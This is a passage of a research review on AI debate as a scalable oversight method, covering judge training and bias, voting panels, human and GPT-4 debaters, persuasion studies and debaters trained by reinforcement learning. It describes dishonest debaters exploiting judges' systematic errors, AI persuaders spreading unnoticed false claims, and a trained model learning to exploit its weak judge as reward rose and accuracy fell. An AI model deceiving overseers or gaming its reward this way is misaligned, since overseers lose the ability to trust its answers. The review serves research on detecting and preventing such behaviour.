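Misreadings should be easy to catch. The judge could restate the question in their own words before the first round, and the honest debater could correct any misunderstanding. This might have saved the first of Irving and Askell's computer science debates, in which the judge misunderstood the question throughout. Inattention is harder to deal with, since these judges were experienced, under no pressure to rush, and able to reread everything. An experimenter could ask them to name each side's best unanswered argument before giving a verdict. That would at least show whether they had noticed the argument that should have decided the debate.

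### Does training help?

The NYU judges received a lot of training. They saw the correct answer after each debate, and later in the project they met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. Much of the resulting advice was about consultancy: judges should ask for plenty of quotes, tell the consultant what story they think supports the other answer, and not trust a consultant just for engaging with them. But everyone received the feedback, and most judges were already experienced when the regular meetings began, so the experiment can't show how much the training helped. The detective study can't show this either, because everyone did the practice round.

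An experimenter could test the effect of training by randomly assigning new judges to receive it or to spend the same time judging without feedback, then testing both groups on fresh questions in a different subject. Irving and Askell suggest trying methods such as practice, peer review, tournaments and argument mapping, which means drawing a diagram of how claims support one another. Michael and colleagues recommend training in calibration, so that judges who say they are 90% sure are right 90% of the time. When their own judges were at least 95% sure, they were right in only 88% of human debates.

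The right training depends on the kind of mistake a judge makes. Suppose two judges are each right in 75% of consultancies. One accepts every correct answer but half of the incorrect ones, so they need to become more suspicious. The other is right 75% of the time whether the consultant defends a correct or an incorrect answer, so more suspicion would only replace one kind of error with another. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal on the LessWrong forum, recommends studying debate judges with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from their tendency to favor one response.

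The *Cognitive Science* agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asks whether developers should give less weight to verdicts that raters are unsure of, or to raters who are often overconfident. It also asks whether people know how long to think. A rater with limited time should decide quickly on very easy questions and on very hard ones, where more thought won't help, and spend more time on those in between. Nobody knows whether people do this when they judge AI outputs. The agenda also covers what judges ask, because a judge who can question an AI system may not choose the most revealing questions.

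Replacing people with AI judges would avoid recruitment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% of COVID-19 claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But some of this lead may come from facts the models learned in training, which would not help on questions whose answers nobody has written down.

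### Better judges or better rules

If developers can identify exceptional judges, they could let only those people judge. Motmans rejects this approach in *Social Scientists in the Quest for AI Alignment*, a commentary for the Metalab of the French business school ESSEC. He argues that a small, privileged group can't convey human values "in all their richness and diversity". He wants researchers to study instead how an AI system's behavior changes with the personality and culture of the people who train it.

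The objection is strongest for questions of value. A judge who is good at working out whether the water level rises when ice melts has no special claim to decide which hiring policy is fair. The objection is much weaker for the physics question, where more diverse values wouldn't change the answer. But many practical questions mix facts and values, and a test of factual judgment could unintentionally favor people of a certain education or background. Irving and Askell share this worry and say that any filter needs careful scrutiny for bias.

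Another response is to design debates that tolerate imperfect judges. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by UK AISI, assumes that people answer at most a small fraction of questions incorrectly, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a statement and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may overrule the human judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. Alice can win only if her argument would survive the judge being wrong about any such set of questions. In theory, this protects against a judge's systematic errors without anyone having to identify them.

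A judge who is wrong about only a "small fraction" of questions could still be wrong in nearly every debate. If people are wrong about 2% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters could steer every debate toward strange questions that fall within that 2%. Someone also has to estimate the fraction, and a commenter on the post asked how an experiment could do this for questions that have no answer key. The reply was that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers to compare with, and that otherwise developers might allow for as many errors as they can without making the system useless.

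Better debate rules reduce how good judges have to be, but judges must still meet some minimum standard. Irving notes that if people are systematically biased, even a debate that explored every possible line of argument could reach unsafe conclusions.

Experimenters can improve both the judges and the rules. Hand-picked judges didn't fix the problems in OpenAI's loosely structured debates, which is a good reason not to rely on talent alone. The rule change proposed at NYU, a compulsory extra round, would help ordinary judges at least as much as exceptional ones. An experiment could test the same rules on a Prolific sample and on a small trained group. If only the trained group does well, a developer would need to find or train thousands of people like them. If both groups do badly, recruiting better judges is unlikely to be enough.

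## Judges' prior beliefs, shared errors and panels

Even a careful, well-trained judge may start a debate believing the wrong answer. Someone who thinks controlled nuclear fusion is impossible will probably distrust a debater who cites a record set by a fusion reactor. Experimenters can avoid such beliefs by choosing questions that nobody has an opinion about, or they can choose questions that people do have opinions about and measure how much debate changes those opinions.

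### Invented stories and real topics

Michael and colleagues took the first approach. Their questions were about science fiction stories, and each participant judged only one question per story. In 91% of the debates, the judge's initial probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%, and in 97% it was between 35% and 65%. If a judge who starts near 50% ends up 90% sure of the right answer, the debate must have caused the change.

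Real overseers rarely start out thinking a claim is equally likely to be true or false. They already have opinions about vaccines, job applicants and whether a new safety method is likely to work. On real topics, a judge can reach a wrong verdict because a prior belief outweighed a good argument, or a right one because they already knew the answer. Judges' prior knowledge has probably affected earlier work, since Recchia and colleagues traced some apparent successes of oversight partly to what the evaluators already knew.

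Fiction therefore isolates the effect of the debate, while real topics are closer to the situation debate is meant for. Answer keys are also harder to find for real topics. Carro and colleagues point out that the subjects people hold the strongest beliefs about, such as polarized political ones, often have no objective answer. Factual questions that many people get wrong are a reasonable compromise.

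### Résumés and gambles

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests studying the effect of known biases by borrowing tasks from psychology and economics, where researchers have already measured how biased people are without a debate.

One candidate is an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and randomly gave them white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell propose adding a few steps of debate about whether to call the applicant back. An argument that relied on the name might look so plainly racist that some judges would decide not to discriminate. With weaker judges, the debate might make the bias worse.

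This task has several drawbacks. The employers didn't know they were in an experiment, whereas judges in a debate would know and might hide their bias. The answer key is only partial, so the experimenter can't assign one debater the correct answer. A debater could also appeal to bias without mentioning the name. Irving and Askell warn that an AI system could learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language, and a debater could similarly claim that an applicant wouldn't "fit in". Experimenters who only looked for openly racist arguments would miss this, but comparing verdicts under the two names would reveal it.

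Choices between gambles are easier to produce in quantity. Erev and colleagues described gambles with 11 adjustable features, enough to reproduce 14 known biases, and a computer can generate new examples. But a short calculation may settle the debate, as with the $2 gamble described earlier. It is also hard to write an answer key, because someone who prefers a certain $2 to a gamble worth $2.20 on average may simply dislike risk, which isn't a mistake. The experimenter can instead ask which option pays more on average, but then the calculation fully answers the question.

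### People with opposite beliefs about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers screened 650 people on Prolific with surveys about COVID-19. They selected 34 with mainstream views, in line with the scientific consensus, and 34 with skeptical views. The questions were 121 claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. A typical claim of this kind is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

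Judges said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources, and judges could ask questions. The study ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table shows judge accuracy before and after the sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
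| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The researchers emphasize that this advantage was 15 points for mainstream judges but only 5 points, which was not significant, for skeptical ones. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups, so the difference came from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate. The difference may also be due to chance, since a statistical model found no significant effect of belief on debate's advantage (p = 0.13).

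In the consultancy sessions, a single adviser often misled judges. According to the published counts, judges sided with the consultant in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right, but also in 63% when it was wrong. About half of the judges who had started with the right answer gave it up when a consultant argued against it. Mainstream judges did so more often than skeptical ones (61% against 39%). Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities defer more to an adviser who cites journals, but the experiment did not test this.

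A weakness of the design is that the two groups were about equally accurate before the debates, at 64.2% and 62.0%. Skeptical views about the pandemic evidently did not lead people to many wrong answers about these claims. The results are therefore good evidence that debate can help people with either outlook, but weaker evidence on whether it corrects the errors that an outlook causes. Testing that requires questions that people with the wrong general belief will usually get wrong.

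### Ten technologies that some people think don't exist

Carro and colleagues wrote such questions about ten scientific and technological developments that many people haven't heard about, including supersonic passenger aircraft, quantum computers, images of black holes and molecules that are mirror images of natural ones. For each topic they wrote one true and one false general statement, then ten pairs of more specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

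For example, the false general statement about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has built one that flies reliably. One specific question is about US policy in the 1970s. The true answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false answer is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Somebody who believes the general statement will find the false answer more natural.

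Participants first chose between the general statements, which sorted them into two groups, and then between the specific ones. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and answered the specific question again. In consultancy, they questioned a single copy over three rounds. The debaters did not know what the judge believed, but each had to argue in line with the general statement that matched its side. In the supersonic debate, one debater cited Concorde's passenger service, while the other argued that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed for commercial use.

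The sorting worked much better than in the COVID-19 experiment. Before the debate, the 47 judges in the main debate group with the true general belief got 61.7% of the specific questions right, and the 45 with the false belief got 20.0% right.

There were five experiments, which together produced 507 judgments. Some of the group sizes in the table follow from the published percentages.

| What participants did | Judges | Right before | Right after |
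|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is the main result (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). After debate, 19 judges in this group changed to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. After consultancy, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet consultancy raised their average confidence from 57% to 73%, a bigger increase than debate produced.

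The third row tests whether a corrected belief carries over to a related question. A judge who read the debate about US policy might then be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit did carry over, because accuracy was almost the same as when the question did not change. But the test was too small to settle this, since their confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points and accuracy on the related questions was not significantly above 50%.

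### How much of the rise came from the debate

The main debate group started almost 10 points below every other group, so some of its improvement could be regression to the mean. If many of these judges guessed and were unlucky, they would do better on a second attempt even without a debate.

Regression to the mean plausibly explains about a quarter of the rise. A quarter of the judges in the group changed their answer. Suppose they learned nothing from the debate, and those who started out right were as likely to change as those who started out wrong. Then 13 or 14 of the 54 who started out wrong would have become right, and 9 or 10 of the 38 who started out right would have become wrong. The group would have gained about 4 correct answers, but it gained 15.

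Members of the groups in the last two rows read the same kind of debate and answered the same question again before any discussion, so their answers can be combined with the main group's. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. After reading the debate, 58 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 switched from right to wrong, a difference that would be very unlikely if debate had no effect (p < 0.001). Because the combined group started close to 50%, its gain of about 10 points is a better estimate of debate's effect than the 16 points in the main result.

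The comparison with consultancy is less convincing. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, but a significant rise in one group and no significant change in the other don't establish a difference between the groups. Final accuracy was 57.6% for the 92 debate judges and 48.8% for the 80 consultancy judges. The 9-point gap is not significant (p = 0.25), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +24 points. Using all 324 debate judges lowers the p-value only to 0.11, because the consultancy group still has just 80.

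If we compare changes in accuracy instead of final accuracies, debate is ahead by 19 points (p = 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests). But this comparison favors debate because the debate group started with lower accuracy. The imbalance in beliefs should have favored consultancy, since 48 judges in that group held the true general belief and 32 held the false one. With equal numbers of each, consultancy's final accuracy would have been about 46%.

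Better assignment of participants would remove most of this uncertainty. The five conditions were separate experiments with different average pay, £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate condition. An experimenter could instead group participants by general belief, then randomly divide each group between debate and consultancy. The two conditions would then have the same mix of beliefs and, apart from chance, the same starting accuracy.

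Two features of the task may also have limited what debate could achieve. First, participants agreed not to look anything up and the debaters had no verified quotes, so judges could only compare claims with their own background knowledge. A judge who had never heard of Concorde, for example, couldn't check a debater's claim about it. Second, experts in the ten fields hadn't checked the statements, and a few look debatable. One general statement labelled "true" is that 3D printing has enabled people to make human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ. Since the general statements determine who holds a false belief, a doubtful one could put well-informed people in the wrong group.

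### AI judges told what to believe

AI judges could often answer correctly before any debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Accuracy changed little for three other proprietary models. It fell for all three small open models, including Gemma 3 4B, which dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The small models' verdicts also depended heavily on which debater's argument came first.

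To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further toward its starting belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false, though neither change was significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

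A belief given by instruction may not be much like a person's own. The model had instructions to answer from an assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may be following the first instruction rather than misunderstanding the arguments.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports another sign, from its COVID-19 study, that simulated judges are poor substitutes for particular people. When GPT-4o used the human participants' personal details to imitate them, its verdicts after a debate matched theirs 66% of the time, compared with 68% without those details. Two judges with the accuracies reported in the paper would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

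### What a majority vote can add

Several judges might do better than a single judge whose beliefs lead to wrong answers. Irving and Askell ask whether teams could make up for the weaknesses of individuals, and mention majority voting as the simplest method. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about independent voters choosing between two answers. If each voter is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. But adding voters makes the majority less accurate if each is right less than half the time.

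The majority of three judges is right when at least two of them are. If each judge is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is 61% for p = 57.6%, the final accuracy in the main debate group, but only 37% for p = 41.3%, the accuracy before the debate.

Voting improves weak judges only modestly. Seven judges who are each 57.6% accurate would reach about 66% together, and it would take about 70 of them to reach the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted from one judge. Voting also only helps if the debate has already brought the individual judges above 50%.

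The formula also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Judges who hold the same false belief tend to be wrong about the same questions. After the main debate, judges were right 70.2% of the time if they started with the true general belief and 44.4% if they started with the false one. Suppose each question has 101 judges who share the same general belief, and that belief is true for half of the questions. The majority would be right on almost all of that half and on only about 13% of the rest, or about 56% overall, which is slightly worse than the 57% expected from a single judge.

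If every panel instead contained equal numbers of both kinds of judges, the same people would give a correct majority about 94% of the time. Each judge is as accurate as before, but those with the true belief now outvote the others more often than not. This is the main argument for diverse panels. It requires that people with different beliefs are available and that the average judge is right more than half the time.

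For the same reason, the accuracy of individual judges isn't enough to predict how well a panel will do. An experimenter also needs to know how often two judges are wrong on the same question. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4% of questions. If both are wrong on about 15%, a second opinion adds little. Shared errors are a concern when the judges are copies of one AI model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones, and this would apply to verdicts too.

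### Voting and discussion in practice

Carro and colleagues tested voting after the experiment by forming 72 groups of three from judges who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it (p = 0.028). Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence gave 65.3%.

The result after the debate is close to what the formula predicts. Three independent judges at 58.6%, the accuracy of the combined debate groups, would have a correct majority 63% of the time. But 72 groups are too few to tell whether the judges' errors were independent. The advantage of weighting by confidence came from only two groups. The rise of 19 points also overstates what voting added, because voting lowers the measured accuracy of judges who start below 50%. Individual members of these groups improved by 13 points.

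Discussion did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, two to four judges read the debate and then talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another condition, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, without being told who or what they were talking to. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

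This is somewhat surprising, because Navajas and colleagues found in 2018 that one minute of discussion in small groups improved their combined judgments. The results may differ because judges who have read the same debate have little new to tell each other. An experimenter could test this by showing each member of a panel a different debate on the same question.

Panels of AI judges produced clearer evidence about conformity. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed a narrow majority of each panel to hold either the true or the false belief. When panels of three had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave up their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. When consensus was not required, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than those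 who were wrong, although that difference could be due to chance.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed several models and personas. In panels of seven Claude copies, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion. The mixed panels varied both models and personas, so it isn't clear which of the two mattered.

They also found no reliable benefit from using seven judges instead of three. This result probably reflects their design more than panels in general. They gave half of the panels a majority with the false belief, and the models seldom abandoned the belief they were told to hold. Panels of three copies of Claude were right 95.5% of the time when the majority held the true belief and 12.1% of the time when it held the false one. If adding judges doesn't change which belief the majority holds, the average accuracy across both kinds of panel will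 stay near 50%.

### Errors that a dishonest debater can look for

So far, the judge's errors have depended on which questions the experimenter happened to choose. In AI debate, the debaters would help choose the questions, and they could be trained to find the ones that judges get wrong.

The prime-counting game shows why a few errors in the judge's beliefs might be enough for the wrong debater to win. Suppose Alice's count of the primes below a million is one too high because she includes 91, which is 7 × 13. Bob narrows the dispute to 91 and asks the judge whether it is prime. If the judge firmly believes that it is, Alice wins, even if the judge is right about every other number. Here Bob could point out that 7 × 13 = 91. The dangerous errors are those that remain after such an explanation, for example because the judge doesn't understand it or doesn't want to believe it.

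*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes systematic errors from random ones. If a judge sometimes slips, asking again or asking more people will reveal the right answer. If the judge is systematically wrong about a question, repeating it doesn't help, and the debate has to reach its conclusion through different questions. Adding similar judges to a panel amounts to asking again, but adding judges with different beliefs can help more because some may not share the error.

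The post's remedy is to let Bob overrule a small fraction of the judge's answers. To stop him from overruling too many, the protocol saves a copy of Bob before the debate. The copy can be asked about a random sample of ordinary questions to check that it overrules no more than the permitted share.

The rule also defeats some true claims. Suppose Bob may overrule the judge on 1% of the numbers below a million. Alice can no longer defend the exact number of primes, 78,498, because one changed answer would make her total wrong. But she can still defend the claim that there are at least 60,000, since 10,000 changed answers would leave 68,498. A commenter on the post worried that many important questions are like the exact count. If a question depends on a few specific facts, these will be a tiny fraction of everything a judge could be asked, so Bob can overrule the judge on all of them.

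Diverse panels are another possible defense. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic judge errors could allow dishonest debaters to win, and argue on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce the risk. Suppose each of three judges is systematically wrong about 2% of questions. If they all share the same errors, a majority of the panel will also be wrong about 2% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, a majority will be wrong about only 0.12%, which leaves a dishonest debater far fewer errors to exploit.

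Voudouris and colleagues also consider it crucial to know how well a panel judges the worst questions a debater can reach, not only how well it judges on average. The technology experiment can't show this, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge, because its debaters defended fixed statements and knew nothing about the judges' beliefs.

An experiment with human debaters could come closer by letting dishonest debaters practice against a panel, learn from its verdicts, and then choose which false answers to defend. If a mixed panel resisted them much better than a panel of like-minded judges with the same individual accuracy, that would be direct evidence that diversity protects against deliberate attack. The judges on the mixed panel would have to differ in the beliefs that matter for the question, and choosing judges of different ages, politics or nationalities may not ensure this. For instance,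 researchers judging a new safety method may disagree about a great deal but all hope that it works.

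## Debaters: human stand-ins, signs of lying, and AI systems

A win for the honest debater is weak evidence about the judge if the liar was unskilled, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends training debaters before measuring judges. Michael and colleagues wanted their debaters to get as close as possible to a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing only their own strategy. If honest debaters win at equilibrium, no better lie is available. But they concede that their debaters may have missed a strategy that defeats debate, or given up too easily. Rereading the transcripts doesn't settle this, because the reader would have to invent the better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it.

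### Signs of lying

Irving and Askell list three signs that a human debater is lying: tone of voice, eye contact, and the extra time it takes to make up a plausible lie. Fluency can also give a debater away, as in the game with the hidden photograph. A judge who notices these signs can pick the honest debater without following the argument. The experiment then measures how well people detect other people's lies, and the result may not apply to an AI system that states falsehoods as fluently as truths.

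Typed debates hide the debaters' voices and faces, but not how long they take to reply. At New York University (NYU), dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so the platform showed the judge neither speech until both debaters had submitted theirs. The judge could still tell that a round had been slow, but not which debater had caused the delay. This method doesn't work with a lone consultant, but the platform could instead release every reply after the same fixed interval.

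Another remedy is to have judges read a completed transcript. This hides delays as well as faces, but the judge can no longer ask questions. Experimenters can also have one judge take part in the debate and a second set of judges read the transcript afterward. If the first judge is right and the readers are wrong, the first judge may have relied on something that isn't in the text. Agreement between them is reassuring but not conclusive, because the first judge's questions are part of the transcript. A judge who became suspicious when a debater paused for a long time might press that debater harder, and readers would see this.

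Some tells remain in written debates, and they can mislead judges. In about three of NYU's human debates, or 13% of those with wrong verdicts, the judge gave too much weight to superficial features of how the honest debater argued. Experimenters can check for tells in the timing and length of speeches by showing people only that information and testing whether they can guess who is lying more often than chance.

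### Two expert debates at OpenAI

Irving and Askell ran into a conflict between hiding tells and helping the judge in their informal debates at OpenAI. They tried to hide tells in the debate about PP and BPP, two classes of problems that a computer can tackle quickly by making random choices. For BPP the computer must be right with high probability, whereas for PP it only needs to be right more than half the time. The debaters wrote a full transcript with very little input from a layperson who was present, and the experimenters then showed it to several other laypeople.

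The lay judge in the room had the best opportunity to notice signs of lying, but still misunderstood the question and chose the liar. By limiting the judge's part in the conversation, the experimenters had also kept the honest debater from noticing the misunderstanding.

They let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate, which was about how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability problems. Solving one means determining whether any choice of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula, such as "x or y if not z", true. Blue, the honest debater, said the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Red claimed that a quantum computer needs only about N² steps for N variables, or 10,000 steps for 100 variables. Nobody has proved which answer is right, so the experimenters relied on both debaters privately believing the same one.

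Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they wrote could be a lie. The judge asked what the technical terms meant and whether the algorithm had to be fast in every case or only on average.

In a shortened version of the transcript, the decisive exchange is about an algorithm Red made up, which repeatedly moves a little "amplitude" from one state of the computer to another. The square of an amplitude is a probability, so the squares must add up to 1. Blue quoted Wikipedia to establish this rule and argued that Red's algorithm breaks it. For example, the squares of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1. If the algorithm moves 0.1 from the larger amplitude to the smaller, both become 0.7, and their squares add up to only 0.98. Red answered that a measurement after each step would correct the total. Blue replied that the rule must also hold before the measurement, and the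 debate reached its limit there. A layperson can check sums like these without knowing how to design a quantum algorithm.

Before reading the transcript, several other people recorded which side they believed and how confident they were. All the judges, including the one who had taken part, correctly identified the honest debater.

The two debates suggest that questions from the judge matter, but they don't measure how much, because the topics differed, there was only one debate of each kind, and the later readers could see the first judge's questions. Irving and Askell present the transcripts as examples, not data. To measure the effect, an experimenter could run debates on the same questions with and without a participating judge, and have new judges read all the transcripts.

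The NYU rules are a reasonable compromise for human debaters, because the judge can type questions but can't see how long each debater takes to answer. With AI debaters, hesitation is no longer a reason to limit questions. Questions may also be less useful to an AI judge. In preliminary tests, Elasky and colleagues found that letting a language model judge question the debaters had no significant effect on its accuracy. But a model that already knows what BPP means doesn't need the help the layperson at OpenAI needed.

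### Human and GPT-4 debaters at New York University

Michael and colleagues tested the effect of debater skill by running some of their debates and consultancies with GPT-4, then a leading model, arguing in place of people. The judges were human in every condition, and the table shows how often they were right.

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy | Dishonest consultants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | 60% |
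| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 87% |

Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, while dishonest GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time. Judges were better at recognizing GPT-4's false answers than its true ones, which they accepted in 74% of cases. GPT-4 didn't hesitate or avoid eye contact, but Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie, or a good argument for the opposite answer, revealed which side it had to defend. With an honest consultant, judges found no such proof and might remain in doubt.

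GPT-4 was also a weak debater when it was honest. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated GPT-4's engagement with its opponents' arguments at 1.6 out of 5 and people's at 2.5.

Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people therefore raised accuracy by 6 points in debate and lowered it by 6 points in consultancy. If the pattern is real, debate becomes more useful as AI systems improve, while relying on a single adviser becomes more dangerous. But neither change is statistically significant. A simple test of whether skill affects the two formats differently gives a p-value of about 0.15, so chance could easily explain the pattern. The researchers also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the project, and the participants changed during the same months.

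Their analysis of mistakes supports the same conclusion. A better honest debater might have avoided the 46% of wrong debate verdicts that involved poor use of the evidence. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which would be harder with a better liar.

However, this analysis covers only the debates that the liars won, so it is much more likely to find mistakes by honest debaters than by dishonest ones. The 46% amounts to about 11 debates. Even if perfect honest play would have saved all of them, better lying would cancel that gain if it changed the result in 11 of the about 130 debates that ended in a correct verdict, or fewer than one in ten. Michael and colleagues accept that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that only further experiments can show which effect is larger.

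The scoring may also have made the NYU liars more cautious than an AI system would be. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability that the judge assigned to their answer. Raising that probability from 5% to 10% therefore added as much to the score as raising it from 50% to 100%, so a losing debater had good reason to keep a low probability from falling further. Suppose the judge gives a liar's answer a 10% probability, and the liar thinks of a bold lie that has a one-in-five chance of raising it to 90% but will otherwise lower it to 2%. Telling the lie would reduce the liar's expected score from about −3.3 to −4.5. A debater rewarded only for winning would tell it anyway, because the alternative is almost certain defeat. Experimenters who want to know how often liars can win should therefore reward them for winning.

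### More persuasive models

Later experiments varied the skill of AI debaters directly. Carro and colleagues report that *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness raised accuracy further. The judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could see.

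More persuasive debaters make a judge more accurate in this kind of task, even though half of them argue for a false answer, because the honest debater gains more from skill. Skill helps an honest debater find more telling passages in the story, but even a skilled liar can't quote a passage that doesn't exist. The honest debater may have a smaller advantage when there is no hidden text to quote. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues studied nine tasks, most of which hid nothing from the judge. They also found that stronger debater models raised judge accuracy, but by less than in earlier work.

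*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained the debating model through self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself and learns from the judge's verdicts. The questions came from a version of QuALITY with two possible answers, and the debater had to defend the wrong one half the time. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had trained to win.

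These results fit Irving and Askell's conjecture that better debaters help a judge who is above some threshold of ability. They also point in the same direction as the NYU comparison, which was too small to be convincing by itself. But the clearest gains come from reading tasks, where honest debaters can support their claims with quotes. The results provide little evidence about what happens when a more skillful liar offers a chain of reasoning that the judge can't follow.

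### Better than champion debaters

Human debaters were the strongest available when Michael and colleagues ran their experiment, but people are no longer the most persuasive debaters in text. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The elite debaters chose the ten policy statements, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

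The debaters moved opinions toward the statement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a conversation about something unrelated. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Across the experiments on laypeople and debaters, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

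Most of the advantage seems to come from how much AI systems write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the human debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI system to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

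This matters because most debate experiments limit how much each side can write. In the technology debates by Carro and colleagues, each side wrote at most 300 words in total, about the length of a single AI message in the persuasion study. With limits like these, AI debaters may not be much more persuasive than good human ones, and the older human results may be a better guide than the persuasion study suggests. If a developer allows long speeches, AI debaters can go well beyond what has been tested with human debaters.

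The persuasion study resembles consultancy more than debate, since the persuader had no opponent. It measured changes of opinion on policy questions that have no answer key, so it can't show how often AI systems lead people to a wrong answer. It does show that people have little protection against false claims when nobody argues the other side. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). An opposing debater could point out those false claims.

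### Training debaters through reinforcement learning

Training capable language models through debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed, became practical only recently. The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues is the most detailed test so far. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who argued that her solution was wrong. The training did not use the answer key. A weaker model gave eight verdicts on each debate, and each debater's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, so if six favored Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

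Kenton and colleagues compared this with training Alice on the same judge's verdicts without Bob. They also trained her directly on the answer key as an upper bound.

| How Alice trained | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weak judge, with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The gain of about two points is small, and the analysis somewhat overstates its certainty because it counts repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer with Bob than without him. Without Bob, her rewards kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to exploit the judge. This matters because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so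 can't stop training at the right moment.

Bob could also exploit the judge, as the early runs with unlimited critiques showed. Kenton and colleagues believe this is likely unless the rules restrict the players. They limited Bob's critiques to 50 to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but may also have prevented him from explaining subtle errors.

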